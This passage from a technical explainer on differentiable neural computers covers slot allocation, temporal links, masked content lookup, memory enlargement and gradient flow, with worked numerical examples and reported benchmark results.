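Sorting slots by usage makes the allocation weighting discontinuous. Suppose the two least-used slots have usages of 0.100 and 0.101. The first gets a weight of 0.9 and the second about 0.09. If the first slot's usage rises by 0.002, the two slots change places in the list and approximately swap weights. The gradient doesn't account for this swap because backpropagation keeps the order fixed and differentiates the formula for that order.

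Graves and colleagues ignored the jumps because "they do not seem to be relevant to learning". The jumps may do little harm because, if two slots are almost equally free, it hardly matters which one receives the new vector, since the read heads can find it later by its content or by the links. A jump matters more when both slots are partly occupied, because the swap determines which old vector the write damages.

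DeepMind's published code (*addressing.py*, 2017) also blocks the gradient from usage back to earlier write weightings. If a write at step 10 makes a slot look occupied at step 50, training can't use that effect to adjust where the earlier write goes. The gradient still passes through the free gates and the read weightings, so the network can learn when to release a slot.

Allocation also fails when the memory is full. If every slot's usage $u$ is 1, every factor $1 - u$ is 0, so the allocation weighting is zero everywhere. If the allocation gate is also 1, the network stores nothing. The write vector then has no effect on any later output, so its gradient is zero. The network has to free a slot before it can allocate again. Some other slot memories avoid this problem by overwriting the least recently used slot.

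Allocation works poorly even before the table is completely full. If 16 slots all have a usage of 0.9, the allocation weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, adding up to about 0.81. The new vector is therefore spread thinly over 16 slots that already hold data.

### Replacing the sort with a softmax

Ben-Ari and Bekker (2017), in *Differentiable Memory Allocation Mechanism For Neural Computing*, removed the sort. They computed the allocation weighting with a softmax over how free each slot is:

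$$a_t(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta^a_t\,(1 - u_t(i))\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta^a_t\,(1 - u_t(j))\right)}$$

The controller also outputs the strength $\beta^a_t$, which is at least 1. For usages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, a strength of 1 gives weights of 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, and a strength of 10 gives 0.0003, 0.98 and 0.02. The weights now change smoothly when two slots swap ranks.

On a version of the repeat copy task, the softmax version learned faster and more steadily than the original DNC and reached a higher accuracy. On bAbI, both reached the same accuracy, but the softmax version took 1.15 seconds per training iteration instead of 2.02. Ben-Ari and Bekker attribute the steadier learning to removing the discontinuity.

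The copy experiment is a weak test of an allocation system. Each input had at most two columns of four bits, which the network had to repeat at most twice. The table had 16 slots, so the network never had to reuse one, and its LSTM controller, with 64 units, could have held eight bits without a table. The speed-up is stronger evidence, although the size of the speed-up must depend on the table and on how quickly the hardware sorts.

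The softmax weights also always add up to 1, unlike those from the sorted list, so a write to a full table spreads over all the stored vectors instead of disappearing. Another problem is that the softmax can't break ties. In an empty table of 16 slots, every slot gets a weight of 1/16 at any strength, and the usages are still equal after the write. If the slots also start with identical contents, the other formulas don't distinguish them either, and the whole table behaves like a single slot. The sort avoids this because it has to put one of the tied slots first.

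### Freed slots that lookup still finds

Freeing a slot lowers its usage but leaves its contents in place. Csordás and Schmidhuber identified this as a fault because content lookup compares the key with every slot, regardless of usage.

Their example is a network that stores a sequence, repeats it, and then does the same with the next one. To know where to start repeating, the network can mark the first vector of each sequence with a tag and search for that tag. It frees each slot after reading it, but the old tag is still in the table when the network stores the second sequence. Sorting the slots by usage helps preserve the tag, because never-used slots have a usage of exactly 0 while freed slots keep a small remainder, so new vectors go to the never-used slots first.

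The search for the tag now finds two slots that match equally well, which is called aliasing. The read therefore returns the average of the two sequences' first vectors. If the read head then follows the links, half its weight moves along the old sequence and half along the new one, so every later vector is a mixture too.

The network could clear the old slots itself, but it has only one write head. Erasing a slot also marks it as occupied again, so a read head would have to return and free it a second time.

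Csordás and Schmidhuber instead multiply the contents of each slot by its retention before the write:

$$M_t(i) = \psi_t(i)\,M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w^w_t(i)\,e_t] + w^w_t(i)\,v_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the erase vector and $v_t$ the write vector. The repair needs no new parameters, since the DNC already computes $\psi_t$.

In theory this should change nothing for content lookup, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. But implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero:

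$$D(k, M(i)) = \frac{k \cdot M(i)}{\|k\|\,\|M(i)\| + \epsilon}$$

Once the stored vector is much shorter than $\epsilon$, the constant dominates the denominator and the similarity falls towards 0.

This works only if the retention is very small. Suppose a key and a stored vector both have length 1 and match perfectly, with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. After a retention of 0.05, as in the worked example above, their similarity is still 0.99998. It falls to 0.5 at a retention of $10^{-6}$ and to about 0.01 at $10^{-8}$. Csordás and Schmidhuber report that free gates are almost 1 in practice, so the retention is very close to 0 when the read weight is also close to 1.

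Partially erasing a stale slot still reduces its effect on reads. If a read splits its weight evenly between the current slot and a stale slot that kept 5% of its contents, it returns half of the current vector plus a fortieth of the stale slot's original vector.

### Why slot reuse worked in one test and failed in another

Graves and colleagues tested slot reuse by giving the network 50 vectors and a table of only 10 slots. The vectors came in 10 random sequences, and the network had to reproduce each sequence before the next one arrived. The controller was feedforward, although the main experiments in the DNC paper use recurrent ones. The trained network repeatedly wrote to the same slots. Its free gate was active while it read and its allocation gate was active while it wrote, as the design intends.

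Csordás and Schmidhuber made the task longer and more variable. They gave the DNC 16 slots, a single read head and an LSTM controller with 32 units, and trained it on 2 to 14 sequences of 1 to 8 vectors each, so an input could contain up to 112 vectors. The original DNC failed, producing blurry output, most visibly from about step 50 onwards. A network with wiped memory and sharper temporal links solved the task without errors.

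In the harder task, the network had to find the start of the current sequence among the remains of earlier ones more times. Capacity does not explain the difference, because the longest sequence in the harder task filled half of the table, as did an average sequence in the easier one. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that the original DNC solves short versions by learning a different key for each repetition, which stops working when there are many repetitions. With a wiped memory, it can use the same key every time.

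They say this is hard to prove, because neither the keys nor the stored vectors are easy to interpret. The feedforward controller in the earlier test complicates the account somewhat, because it has no state in which to count repetitions, so any variation in its keys would have had to come from the table or the previous reads. The error-free result also comes from a network with both repairs, so it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to stale contents and how much to blurred links.

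The two experiments are compatible if they measure different parts of the system. The first shows that the network can learn to free and reallocate slots, and the second shows that finding the right slot afterwards becomes unreliable as stale contents accumulate.

### Giving a trained network a larger table

The allocation formula does not depend on the size of the table. If any slot is empty, the first one in the sorted list gets a weight of 1, whether there are 50 slots or 5,000. Graves and colleagues concluded that a trained DNC can be given a larger memory without retraining.

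A differentiable neural computer trained with 256 slots learned to follow paths through a graph. Its input listed the graph's connections, and it stored each one in its own slot. The trained network was then tested with different numbers of slots and connections to see how many of 100 paths it followed without a mistake. With more slots, it could handle larger graphs, and it appeared to use all the slots it had.

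Later tests on other tasks gave worse results. Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, trained DNCs with 50 slots on inputs of 5 to 15 elements and then replaced the memory with one of 500 slots. They compared a standard LSTM controller with a constrained one meant to return to familiar states on long inputs. For the constrained version, they squashed the cell state into the range from −1 to 1 and added a training penalty that pulls similar states closer together. The table below gives the longest input on which the median of ten training runs stayed above 95%.

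| Task | Standard, 50 slots | Standard, 500 slots | Constrained, 50 slots | Constrained, 500 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 23 | 10 | 48 | 15 |
| Copy | 17 | 10 | 39 | 150 |
| Differences between neighbours | 24 | 20 | 37 | 250 |
| Binary addition | 40 | 60 | 41 | 400 |
| Circular shift | 16 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| Logic formulas | 32 | 25 | 29 | 20 |
| Search | 18 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The standard network got worse on every task except addition, although its best runs on copying, differences and addition generalized to longer inputs. The constrained network improved a great deal on three tasks. On sorting, it fell below the 95% threshold early but stayed at about 90% almost up to 500 elements. Both versions used the same memory formulas, so much of the outcome depends on what the controller learned, which varies between training runs.

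Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, trained a DNC with 200 slots to find shortest paths in graphs of up to 75 connections. When they enlarged the memory to 1,000 slots, accuracy fell to nearly zero for graphs of every size, including those the network had handled before. They traced this loss of accuracy to content lookup.

As in the NTM, a larger table needs a higher key strength to keep the weighting equally concentrated. At a key strength of 6, if one slot matches the key perfectly and all the others have a similarity of 0, the matching slot gets a weight of 0.67 in a table of 200 slots and 0.29 in a table of 1,000. The controller learned its key strengths on the smaller table and receives no signal that the table has grown.

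Shamshoum and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the key strength by a constant below 1. They found by search that 0.85 worked for a table twice the original size and 0.65 for one five times the size. In the example, dividing the key strength of 6 by 0.65 raises the weight of the matching slot from 0.29 back up to 0.91. With this change, the network solved much larger graphs than it saw in training, but it lost some accuracy on small ones, which leave most of the enlarged table empty.

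They removed that loss by letting the table grow with the input. The network starts with the 200 slots it had in training and an unchanged key strength. Whenever it has allocated more than 65% of the slots, the table doubles and the constant shrinks by a factor of 0.85. Graves and colleagues had proposed a similar memory in 2016 that adds slots whenever the lowest usage in the table passes a threshold, but without adjusting the lookup.

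## How the differentiable neural computer finds contents and follows write order

Each read head of a DNC mixes a content weighting with a forward and a backward weighting that it gets from the temporal links. The read modes set the proportions:

$$w^r_t = \pi_t[1]\,b_t + \pi_t[2]\,c_t + \pi_t[3]\,f_t$$

Here $b_t$ is the backward weighting, $c_t$ the content weighting and $f_t$ the forward weighting. Each read head has its own read modes, which come from a softmax and so are positive and add up to 1. If the forward mode is near 1, the head steps through the slots in write order and its key has almost no effect.

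To replay a stored sequence, a head can use content lookup to find the first vector, then follow the forward links. Two heads can also use different modes at the same time. Graves and colleagues gave a trained DNC a starting station and a list of lines to take on the London Underground, and it followed the route. One read head moved along the links to fetch the instructions in order, while the other used content lookup to find the stored connection that matched the current station and line.

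### Recording the order of writes

The entry $L[i,j]$ of the temporal link matrix is close to 1 if the network wrote slot $i$ directly after slot $j$. To add such an entry, the DNC has to know which slot it wrote last, and that write may have happened many steps ago. It keeps this information in the precedence weighting $p_t$, which starts at 0:

$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_i w^w_t(i)\Big)\,p_{t-1} + w^w_t$$

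If the write weights $w^w_t$ add up to 1, they completely replace the old precedence weighting. If the write gate is closed, the write weights are all 0 and the precedence weighting doesn't change.

The link matrix also starts at 0 and changes at every step:

$$L_t[i,j] = \left(1 - w^w_t(i) - w^w_t(j)\right)L_{t-1}[i,j] + w^w_t(i)\,p_{t-1}(j)$$

The factor in brackets removes old links into and out of any slot the network has just written. The last term adds a link from the previously written slot to the one just written. The diagonal stays at 0 because Graves and colleagues saw no clear way to follow a link from a slot to itself.

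Each head then computes its forward and backward weightings from the slots it read on the previous step:

$$f_t = L_t\,w^r_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = L_t^{\top}\,w^r_{t-1}$$

Suppose a table has four slots and the network writes to slots 4, 1 and 3, each time with a weight of 1.

| Write | Precedence afterwards | Links afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| slot 4 | slot 4 | none |
| slot 1 | slot 1 | $L[1,4] = 1$ |
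| slot 3 | slot 3 | $L[1,4] = 1$, $L[3,1] = 1$ |

The first write creates no link because nothing came before it. The third write leaves $L[1,4]$ alone because it touches neither slot 1 nor slot 4. The finished matrix is

$$L = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{bmatrix}$$

A head that has just read slot 4 has the weighting $(0,0,0,1)$. Multiplying $L$ by it picks out the fourth column, $(1,0,0,0)$, so the head moves to slot 1. Multiplying again gives the first column, $(0,0,1,0)$, which is slot 3. The third column is all zeros, so one more forward step gives a weighting of zeros and the read returns nothing. Multiplying by the transpose of $L$ instead moves the head from slot 3 back to slot 1 and then to slot 4.

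Pérez-Ortiz (2017), in *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers*, compares the link matrix to a chronicle of the writes and shows how to read an example. In the example, row 4 is empty but column 4 is not, so the sequence starts at slot 4. Row 2 and column 2 are both empty, so slot 2 is unused.

The network keeps track of write order even when it pauses between writes. Suppose it writes to slot 1, spends 50 steps reading with the write gate at 0, and then writes to slot 3. Neither the precedence weighting nor the matrix changes during those 50 steps, so the write to slot 3 still creates the link from slot 1. The network can also record the order of writes to non-adjacent slots, because a link can join any two slots.

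Rewriting a slot breaks the chain, however. If the network now writes to slot 1 again, the update deletes both links that touch slot 1 and adds one from slot 3 to slot 1, which leaves slot 4 with no outgoing link. The DNC's formula doesn't join the rewritten slot's two neighbours, as a program normally would when removing an item from a linked list. Writing to slot 3 twice in a row also breaks the chain, because the second write deletes the link from slot 1 to slot 3 and can't add a new one, since the diagonal must stay at 0. The links therefore work better for sequences that the network writes once and then reads than for sequences that it edits.

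Graves and colleagues measured what the links contribute by training DNCs with and without them to copy sequences of 1 to 100 random six-bit vectors. They used a feedforward controller and ran each version 20 times. In the networks with links, error dropped suddenly when they learned a copying procedure that worked for longer sequences. The networks without links could not easily solve the task, partly because only 64 different six-bit vectors exist. A sequence of 100 must therefore contain repeats, and a key that matches the bits alone can't tell them apart.

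### How the stored value distorts the lookup

Csordás and Schmidhuber found three weaknesses in the DNC and considered the one in content lookup the most important. A key usually specifies only part of a slot, since the lookup is meant to retrieve the rest. But cosine similarity compares the whole key with the whole slot, so the part still to be retrieved also affects the score.

In the earlier example, a network tags the first vector of a sequence. Each slot has 16 elements. One holds the tag, which is 1 in the tagged slot and 0 in the others, and the other 15 hold data, each equal to 1 or −1. To find the tagged slot, the controller emits a key with a 1 in the tag position and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of the key and the tagged slot is 1, the key has length 1, and the slot has length $\sqrt{16} = 4$. The cosine is therefore $1/(1 \times 4) = 0.25$, although the slot matches everything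 the key specifies.

The softmax then has little to work with. If the table has 15 other slots, all with a similarity of 0, and the key strength is 5, the weight on the tagged slot is

$$\frac{e^{5 \times 0.25}}{e^{5 \times 0.25} + 15} = \frac{3.49}{18.49} \approx 0.19$$

so about four fifths of the read comes from the wrong slots. If the comparison involved only the tag element, the cosine would be 1 and the weight would be $148.4/163.4 \approx 0.91$.

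Wider slots make this worse. If a slot of width $W$ has one tag element and every data element has the same magnitude as the tag, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{W}$. At the width of 64 that Csordás and Schmidhuber used for question answering, that is only 0.125.

The controller could compensate for uniformly low scores by emitting a higher key strength. In the example, a key strength of 20 restores the weight of 0.91. A higher key strength can't help when the stored data give a worse match a higher score than a better one. Suppose the key specifies two elements, both 1. One slot matches both and has 14 data elements of 1 or −1, so its cosine is 0.35. Another slot matches only one, with 0 in the other position, but its data elements are 0.3 or −0.3. Its cosine is 0.47, so raising the key strength moves more weight to this worse match.

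This fault is separate from the flattening that Shamshoum and colleagues found when they enlarged the table of a trained DNC. That flattening depends on the number of slots.

### Masking the unknown part

Csordás and Schmidhuber had the controller emit a mask $m_t$ along with each key. The mask has one number per element of a slot, and it multiplies both the key and the stored vectors before the comparison:

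$$c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_t\, D(k_t \odot m_t,\ M(i) \odot m_t)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_t\, D(k_t \odot m_t,\ M(j) \odot m_t)\right)}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the key strength, $D$ is the cosine similarity and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The search includes elements with mask values near 1 and ignores those with values near 0. In the example with two specified elements, masking out the data raises the cosine of the correct slot to 1 and puts the half-matching slot at 0.71. The write head also uses a mask when searching for a slot to update.

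The masks never reach 0. The controller's raw output $\hat m_t$ passes through a sigmoid, and the result is rescaled to lie between a floor $\delta$ and 1:

$$m_t = \sigma(\hat m_t)(1 - \delta) + \delta$$

The floor $\delta$ helps training by keeping the mask away from 0. Element $j$ adds $m_j^2\,k_j\,M(i,j)$ to the dot product of the key and slot $i$. If $m_j$ is almost 0, small changes to the key, the stored value or the mask barely alter the score, so the gradient vanishes and training can't learn to use a masked element that would have been useful. Csordás and Schmidhuber used $\delta = 0.1$ and found that $\delta = 0$ slowed learning on associative recall. They also suggest starting the biases of the mask outputs at 1, which gives an initial mask of about 0.76, so that every element takes part in the search at first.

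With the floor, the data still affects the score slightly. In the tag example, a mask of 1 on the tag and 0.1 on the data gives a cosine of 0.93 and a weight of 0.88, compared with a weight of 0.91 for a perfect mask. But the floor also reduces a problem with the cosine. When the mask leaves only one element, the cosine depends on that element's sign and not its size, so an untagged slot with a stray 0.01 in the tag position would score almost as high as the tagged one. With the floor, that slot's similarity is about 0.03.

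Other designs separate key and value permanently. The DNC variant in *Augmenting Differentiable Neural Computer with Read Network and Key-Value Memory* stores a key-value pair in each location. The fixed address vectors that Gulcehre and colleagues added to the NTM identify a location but can't describe what it currently holds. In a transformer, every stored item has its own key and value, and the lookup compares the query with the keys alone, so it doesn't have the DNC's lookup fault. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* doesn't address this difference. Its proof that the two architectures are equivalent scores each query against the stored values, whereas the standard attention formula, also given in the paper, scores it against the keys.

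Unlike a fixed division, a mask can change from one query to the next. To test whether a network would make use of this, Csordás and Schmidhuber gave it 2 to 16 vectors, each made of two halves of eight elements. They then showed it the first halves in a new order and asked for the second halves, and afterwards did the reverse. The mask changed when the query switched halves, and the elements it selected in the two phases were almost complementary.

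On associative recall, they trained each version of the DNC from 12 random seeds. The two best versions both used masking, and many of their runs learned much faster than runs without it. But with slots of width 20 and one read head, masks and the link repair described below increase the number of controller outputs from 88 to 130 per step.

### How the links blur

In the trace of slots 4, 1 and 3, each write had a weight of exactly 1 on a single slot. In a trained network, part of each write lands on other slots, and the link matrix records that part too. Suppose the network puts 0.9 of one write on slot 4 and 0.9 of the next on slot 1. The link from slot 4 to slot 1 is then only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the matrix also contains weak links to and from the slots that received the rest.

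Each later write weakens the link further, by a fraction equal to the total write weight on its two slots. If each of the next 20 writes leaks a weight of 0.01 onto both slot 1 and slot 4, the link shrinks by 2% each time and ends at about 0.54. Links between slots that have held their contents for a long time therefore become the least reliable.

These losses compound when a head follows several links in a row, because each step applies the matrix to the blurred result of the previous one. If every link passes on 0.9 of the weight to the right slot, then after ten steps the right slot holds only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ of it.

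Csordás and Schmidhuber's repair applies the NTM's sharpening operation, written $S$ here, to the forward and backward weightings:

$$f_t = S(L_t\,w^r_{t-1},\ s^f_t), \qquad b_t = S(L_t^{\top}w^r_{t-1},\ s^b_t)$$

The controller emits the exponents $s^f_t$ and $s^b_t$ for each read head, and both are at least 1. If a step moves 0.9 of the weight to the right slot and 0.1 to a wrong one, an exponent of 2 raises the right slot's share to 0.99. If each link keeps 0.9 of the weight and all the stray weight falls on one wrong slot, the right slot's share settles at about 0.98 over many steps instead of decaying.

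Sharpening stops noise from growing along the chain but leaves it in the link matrix. If a wrong slot already has more weight than the right one, sharpening also makes the mistake worse, because a higher exponent moves still more weight to the wrong slot.

At the end of a sequence, the forward weighting should be all zeros, so renormalising it would mean dividing zero by zero. To avoid this, Csordás and Schmidhuber add a small constant to every weight before sharpening. An all-zero weighting then becomes an equal weight on every slot, so a head that steps past the last vector reads the average of the whole table instead of the zeros the original DNC would return.

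They compared two networks on the repeat copy task with many sequences. Both wiped freed slots, but only one used sharpening. In the network without sharpening, the forward weighting rarely came close to 1 on any slot and became more blurred with each repetition. The read modes showed that the head relied almost entirely on content lookup. The weight on the forward mode rose slightly at the start of each repetition and then fell back. On the same input, the network with sharpening kept the forward weighting sharp to the end of each repetition and used the forward links every time.

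The network without sharpening could therefore retrieve a sequence in order with hardly any help from the links. Content lookup can do this if the network stores a running count with each vector and then looks up the counts in order, although Pérez-Ortiz writes that copying needs a step-by-step addressing that content lookup can't provide. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that their network learned something like this. Their LSTM controller could keep the count in its own state, whereas Graves and colleagues used a feedforward controller in their copying test, which could not. This may explain why that network did so much worse without links.

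### Where each repair helped

Wiping and sharpening were the two repairs that had solved the repeat copy task with many sequences, and adding masking to them helped little. This is probably because a network with usable links seldom needs content lookup on that task.

On associative recall, masking helped and sharpening made the results worse. The network stored up to 16 items of three vectors each and had to output the item that followed the one in the query. The main difficulty is finding the right item. The chain to follow afterwards is short, so little blur builds up for sharpening to remove. This may explain why sharpening didn't help, but not why it did harm. Csordás and Schmidhuber leave that question open and recommend testing on each task whether sharpening helps.

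They also compared combinations of the repairs on the 20 bAbI tasks after 500,000 training iterations. Each network had 256 slots of width 64 and four read heads. It read the stories one word at a time and had three blank steps before each answer, so that it could make several lookups in a row. The table gives the mean error over all tasks and the spread between training runs.

| Masking | Wiping of freed slots | Sharpened links | Mean error |
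|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 16.9% ± 5.2 |
| no | yes | yes | 15.3% ± 3.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 11.0% ± 3.8 |
| yes | no | yes | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
| yes | yes | no | 9.5% ± 1.6 |

The first row is their reimplementation of the DNC, which came close to the mean of 16.7% that Graves and colleagues reported. The best version, with masking and wiping, reduced that figure by 43%.

Most of the gain comes from masking. The repaired version without it was only 1.6 points better than the plain DNC, while the three versions with masking all had errors between 9.5% and 11.0%. The differences among those three are small compared with the spread between runs, so their order means little. Csordás and Schmidhuber conclude that wiping helped in every experiment, but the bAbI figures don't show this, since adding it to masking and sharpening changed the error from 10.5% to 11.0%. They tested no version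 with a single repair, so the table doesn't show how well masking works alone.

The gains were largest on tasks where the network must pick out particular facts from a story. On questions that require two supporting facts, the mean error was 29.0% for the plain DNC, 18.6% with wiping and sharpening, and 6.9% with masking and wiping. On questions about the order of events, the mean errors were 24.8%, 20.0% and 2.0%, respectively.

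No combination helped with task 16, in which the network must infer an animal's colour from other animals of the same kind. The error stayed between 53% and 55%. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, traced this to the training data. A network can answer about half the questions correctly by picking the colour the story mentions most often, and training tends to get stuck on that strategy.

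Sharpening brought no benefit on bAbI because links are of little use for the task. A link leads from one stored word to the next, while the clues to a question may lie several irrelevant sentences apart. Franke and colleagues inspected the read modes of a DNC trained on bAbI and found that it used only content lookup when it answered. When they removed the link matrix and everything connected with it, the mean error was 17.6%, close to the original DNC's 16.7%, and the spread between runs fell from 7.6 to 1.6 points. The two models were different implementations, so the smaller spread may have other causes.

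With the original bAbI settings, the link mechanism accounted for half of the memory used in training, mainly because a table of 256 slots needs a link matrix of 65,536 entries at every time step. Removing the mechanism cut training memory by 30% to 70% and training time by 10% to 50%, depending on the configuration. Graves and colleagues also proposed a sparse version of the matrix, which keeps the links but takes less memory and time.

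*A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a DNC with two tables, one for recent information and one for information the network has already retrieved from the first. Its heads read both tables by content lookup alone, and its mean error on bAbI was 2.5%.

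## How gradients pass through a slot memory

A read can be wrong because a slot held the wrong vector or because the head looked in the wrong slot. Training corrects these errors by different routes. If the table and the weighting both change slightly, the read $r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,M_t(i)$ changes by

$$dr_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,dM_t(i) + \sum_i M_t(i)\,dw_t(i)$$

The sum over $dM$ is the content path, which leads back to the steps that wrote the slots. The sum over $dw$ is the address path, which leads back to the keys, gates and shifts that produced the weighting. The address path also reaches the steps that wrote the stored vectors, because content lookup compares a key with those vectors.

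### Through the stored contents

Suppose the network writes a vector to slot $i$ at step $s$ and reads it at step $t$. The write head acts on the whole table at every step in between. With its outputs held fixed, the NTM's write formula gives this derivative for entry $j$ of the slot from one step to the next:

$$\frac{\partial M_k(i,j)}{\partial M_{k-1}(i,j)} = 1 - w_k(i)\,e_k(j)$$

Here $w_k(i)$ is the write weight on the slot and $e_k(j)$ is the erase value. If the write head does not write to the slot, the factor is 1 and the gradient passes unchanged over any number of steps. If it overwrites the slot completely, the factor is 0, which is correct because the old vector no longer affects anything.

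A soft write aimed at one slot usually puts a little weight on the others too. If a slot receives a stray weight of 0.01 and the erase value is 1, the write multiplies the gradient through that slot by $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$. After 200 such writes, $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$ of the gradient is left, and after 1,000, about 0.00004. The originally stored value shrinks at the same rate.

The controller can protect the slot by lowering the erase value. With an erase value of 0.1, about 82% of the gradient survives 200 stray writes, but the unwanted additions still pile up in the slot. The DNC can protect the whole table more directly by closing its write gate, which brings the factor multiplying the gradient at each step close to 1 for every slot.

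The write and read weights scale the gradient too. From the add vector $a_s$ to the later read, the full content path is

$$\frac{\partial r_t(j)}{\partial a_s(j)} = \sum_i w^w_s(i)\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{t}\left(1 - w^w_k(i)\,e_k(j)\right)\right] w^r_t(i)$$

If the network writes a vector with a weight of 0.9, 200 stray writes leave 0.13 of it, and the network then reads it with a weight of 0.9, the gradient is $0.9 \times 0.13 \times 0.9 \approx 0.11$. All the factors lie between 0 and 1, so this path can weaken a gradient but can't make it explode. Exploding gradients must come from the controller's own recurrence, from the addresses, or from many writes whose gradients add up in shared parameters.

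### Through the addresses

Differentiating the softmax of content lookup, with similarities $K_i$ and key strength $\beta$, gives

$$\frac{\partial w(i)}{\partial K_i} = \beta\,w(i)\,(1 - w(i)), \qquad \frac{\partial w(i)}{\partial K_j} = -\beta\,w(i)\,w(j)$$

The sensitivity is small when the slot's weight is close to 0 or 1. The table below gives the numbers for the NTM's lookup over 128 slots, where one slot matches the key perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0. The last column gives the share of the gradient left in any one of the other slots after the write head aims 200 writes at the matching slot, with the same key strength and an erase value of 1.

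| Key strength | Weight on the match | Sensitivity of that weight | Gradient left in another slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

At a key strength of 1, a read returns almost the plain average of the table and barely responds to the key. At 10, the read is clean and other slots keep their contents, but almost no gradient reaches the key. The read is most sensitive to the key at a strength of about 5.2, where more than a third of the read still comes from the wrong slots. In a table of 1,000 slots, this peak moves up to about 7.2. The controller therefore needs a blurred lookup to learn where to look and a sharp one to store anything for long.

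A sharp lookup does no harm if it has found the right slot, but if it has found a wrong one, training can barely raise the right slot's weight. Suppose the key matches a wrong slot perfectly and the right slot has a similarity of 0. At a key strength of 10, the right slot's weight is 0.00005 and its sensitivity is 0.0005, compared with 0.018 at a key strength of 5. Training can also lower the wrong slot's score, where the sensitivity is 0.06, but this spreads the released weight evenly over the other 127 slots instead of sending it to the right one.

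The effect on the read itself follows by adding up the changes in all the weights:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial K_i} = \beta\,w(i)\,(M(i) - r)$$

In the two-slot example near the start, where the slots held 2 and 6 and the read returned 3.2, this gives $0.3 \times (6 - 3.2) = 0.84$, as before. If slot $i$ holds the same vector that the read returned, the gradient is zero whatever the slot's weight, because shifting weight toward that slot would not change the result. The address path therefore carries a gradient only when the slots differ.

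The weighting that an NTM head carries over between steps is also a recurrent state. The interpolation gate passes back a share $1-g_t$ of its gradient, so a head that moves only by position can preserve it for many steps. Sharpening is less stable. If a head splits its weight almost evenly between two slots, an exponent of 2 roughly doubles the small difference between them at every step. A split of 0.5005 and 0.4995 becomes 0.89 and 0.11 after ten steps, and the derivative of the final weight with respect to the initial one is about 400. Once the weighting has settled on one slot, sharpening shrinks gradients. Gradients through the address path can therefore explode or vanish, depending on how the head's weight is distributed. In the DNC, the address path also runs through the allocation sort, which passes back only part of the error.

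### Writes and reads have to be learned together

A write reduces the error only if a later read retrieves what it stored, and a read helps only if an earlier write stored something useful. Suppose the network stores a needed vector in slot 7, but the read head later focuses on slot 40 and leaves a weight of 0.001 on slot 7. Training has to raise this weight, but by the formulas above, the gradient that moves the read head toward slot 7 is proportional to it, $\beta \times 0.001 \times (M(7) - r)$. The gradient for what the earlier step stores in slot 7 is also proportional to 0.001.

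If all slots begin with the same contents and every head spreads its weight evenly, the table behaves like a single slot, as it can with softmax allocation. Then $M(i) - r$ is zero everywhere, and neither the read head nor the write head receives any signal about where to look. Shifting an even weighting leaves it even, so the slots have to differ at the outset. This is one reason why the initial contents of the table matter.

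If the slots start out slightly different, learning can begin through their contents. When a write and a later read are both spread evenly over 128 slots, and nothing erases the slots in between, the add vector receives $\sum_i \frac{1}{128} \times \frac{1}{128} = \frac{1}{128}$ of the gradient at the read vector. This is small but not zero, so the controller can learn to store something useful even while the memory acts as one blurred slot. As the contents drift apart, the addresses start to receive a gradient too.

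Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio (2017), in *Memory Augmented Neural Networks with Wormhole Connections*, call the difficulty the reader/writer synchronization problem. Their model, TARDIS, avoids most of it by writing according to a fixed rule. It fills the slots in order and, once the table is full, overwrites whichever slot it has just read, so it only has to learn where to read. TARDIS solved associative recall, a task that the earlier version of their modified NTM, with hard addressing and separate read and write heads, had failed. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

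This circular dependence can also lead the controller to ignore the table. An LSTM controller receives a useful gradient through its own state from the first update, but almost none through the table. When Gulcehre and colleagues trained TARDIS with a reward based on the accuracy of its predictions, the model often relied on the LSTM's internal memory. They then based the reward on a prediction made from the vector read and the current input, without the hidden state.

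### Wormholes through time

If a network does learn to store and find a vector, the table gives the error a shortcut. Gulcehre and colleagues call this a wormhole connection. They analyse a plain recurrent network that stores projections of its own hidden states:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + V r_t + U x_t), \qquad r_t = A\,h_{i_t}$$

Here $i_t$ is the step at which the network wrote the slot that it reads at step $t$. The derivative of a late state with respect to an early one splits into two parts:

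$$\frac{\partial h_{t_1}}{\partial h_{t_0}} = Q_{t_1 t_0} + R_{t_1 t_0}$$

$Q$ is the product of the recurrent factors over every step between $t_0$ and $t_1$. Pascanu and colleagues showed that it vanishes exponentially if each factor is below 1. $R$ collects all the paths that pass through at least one read. Each of these paths skips the steps between the write and the read, so for long gaps the size of the derivative depends mainly on the shortest path.

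Over a gap of 100 steps with a recurrent factor of 0.9, the path through every step scales the gradient by about 0.00003, as in the one-unit network. If the network writes a state to a slot 4 steps after $t_0$ and reads it 3 steps before $t_1$, the gradient can instead cross 7 recurrent steps and one wormhole, which scales it by $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ and by the effect of $V$ and $A$. Both matrices must be initialized at a suitable scale, because a long chain of wormholes multiplies the gradient by them repeatedly and can make it vanish or explode again.

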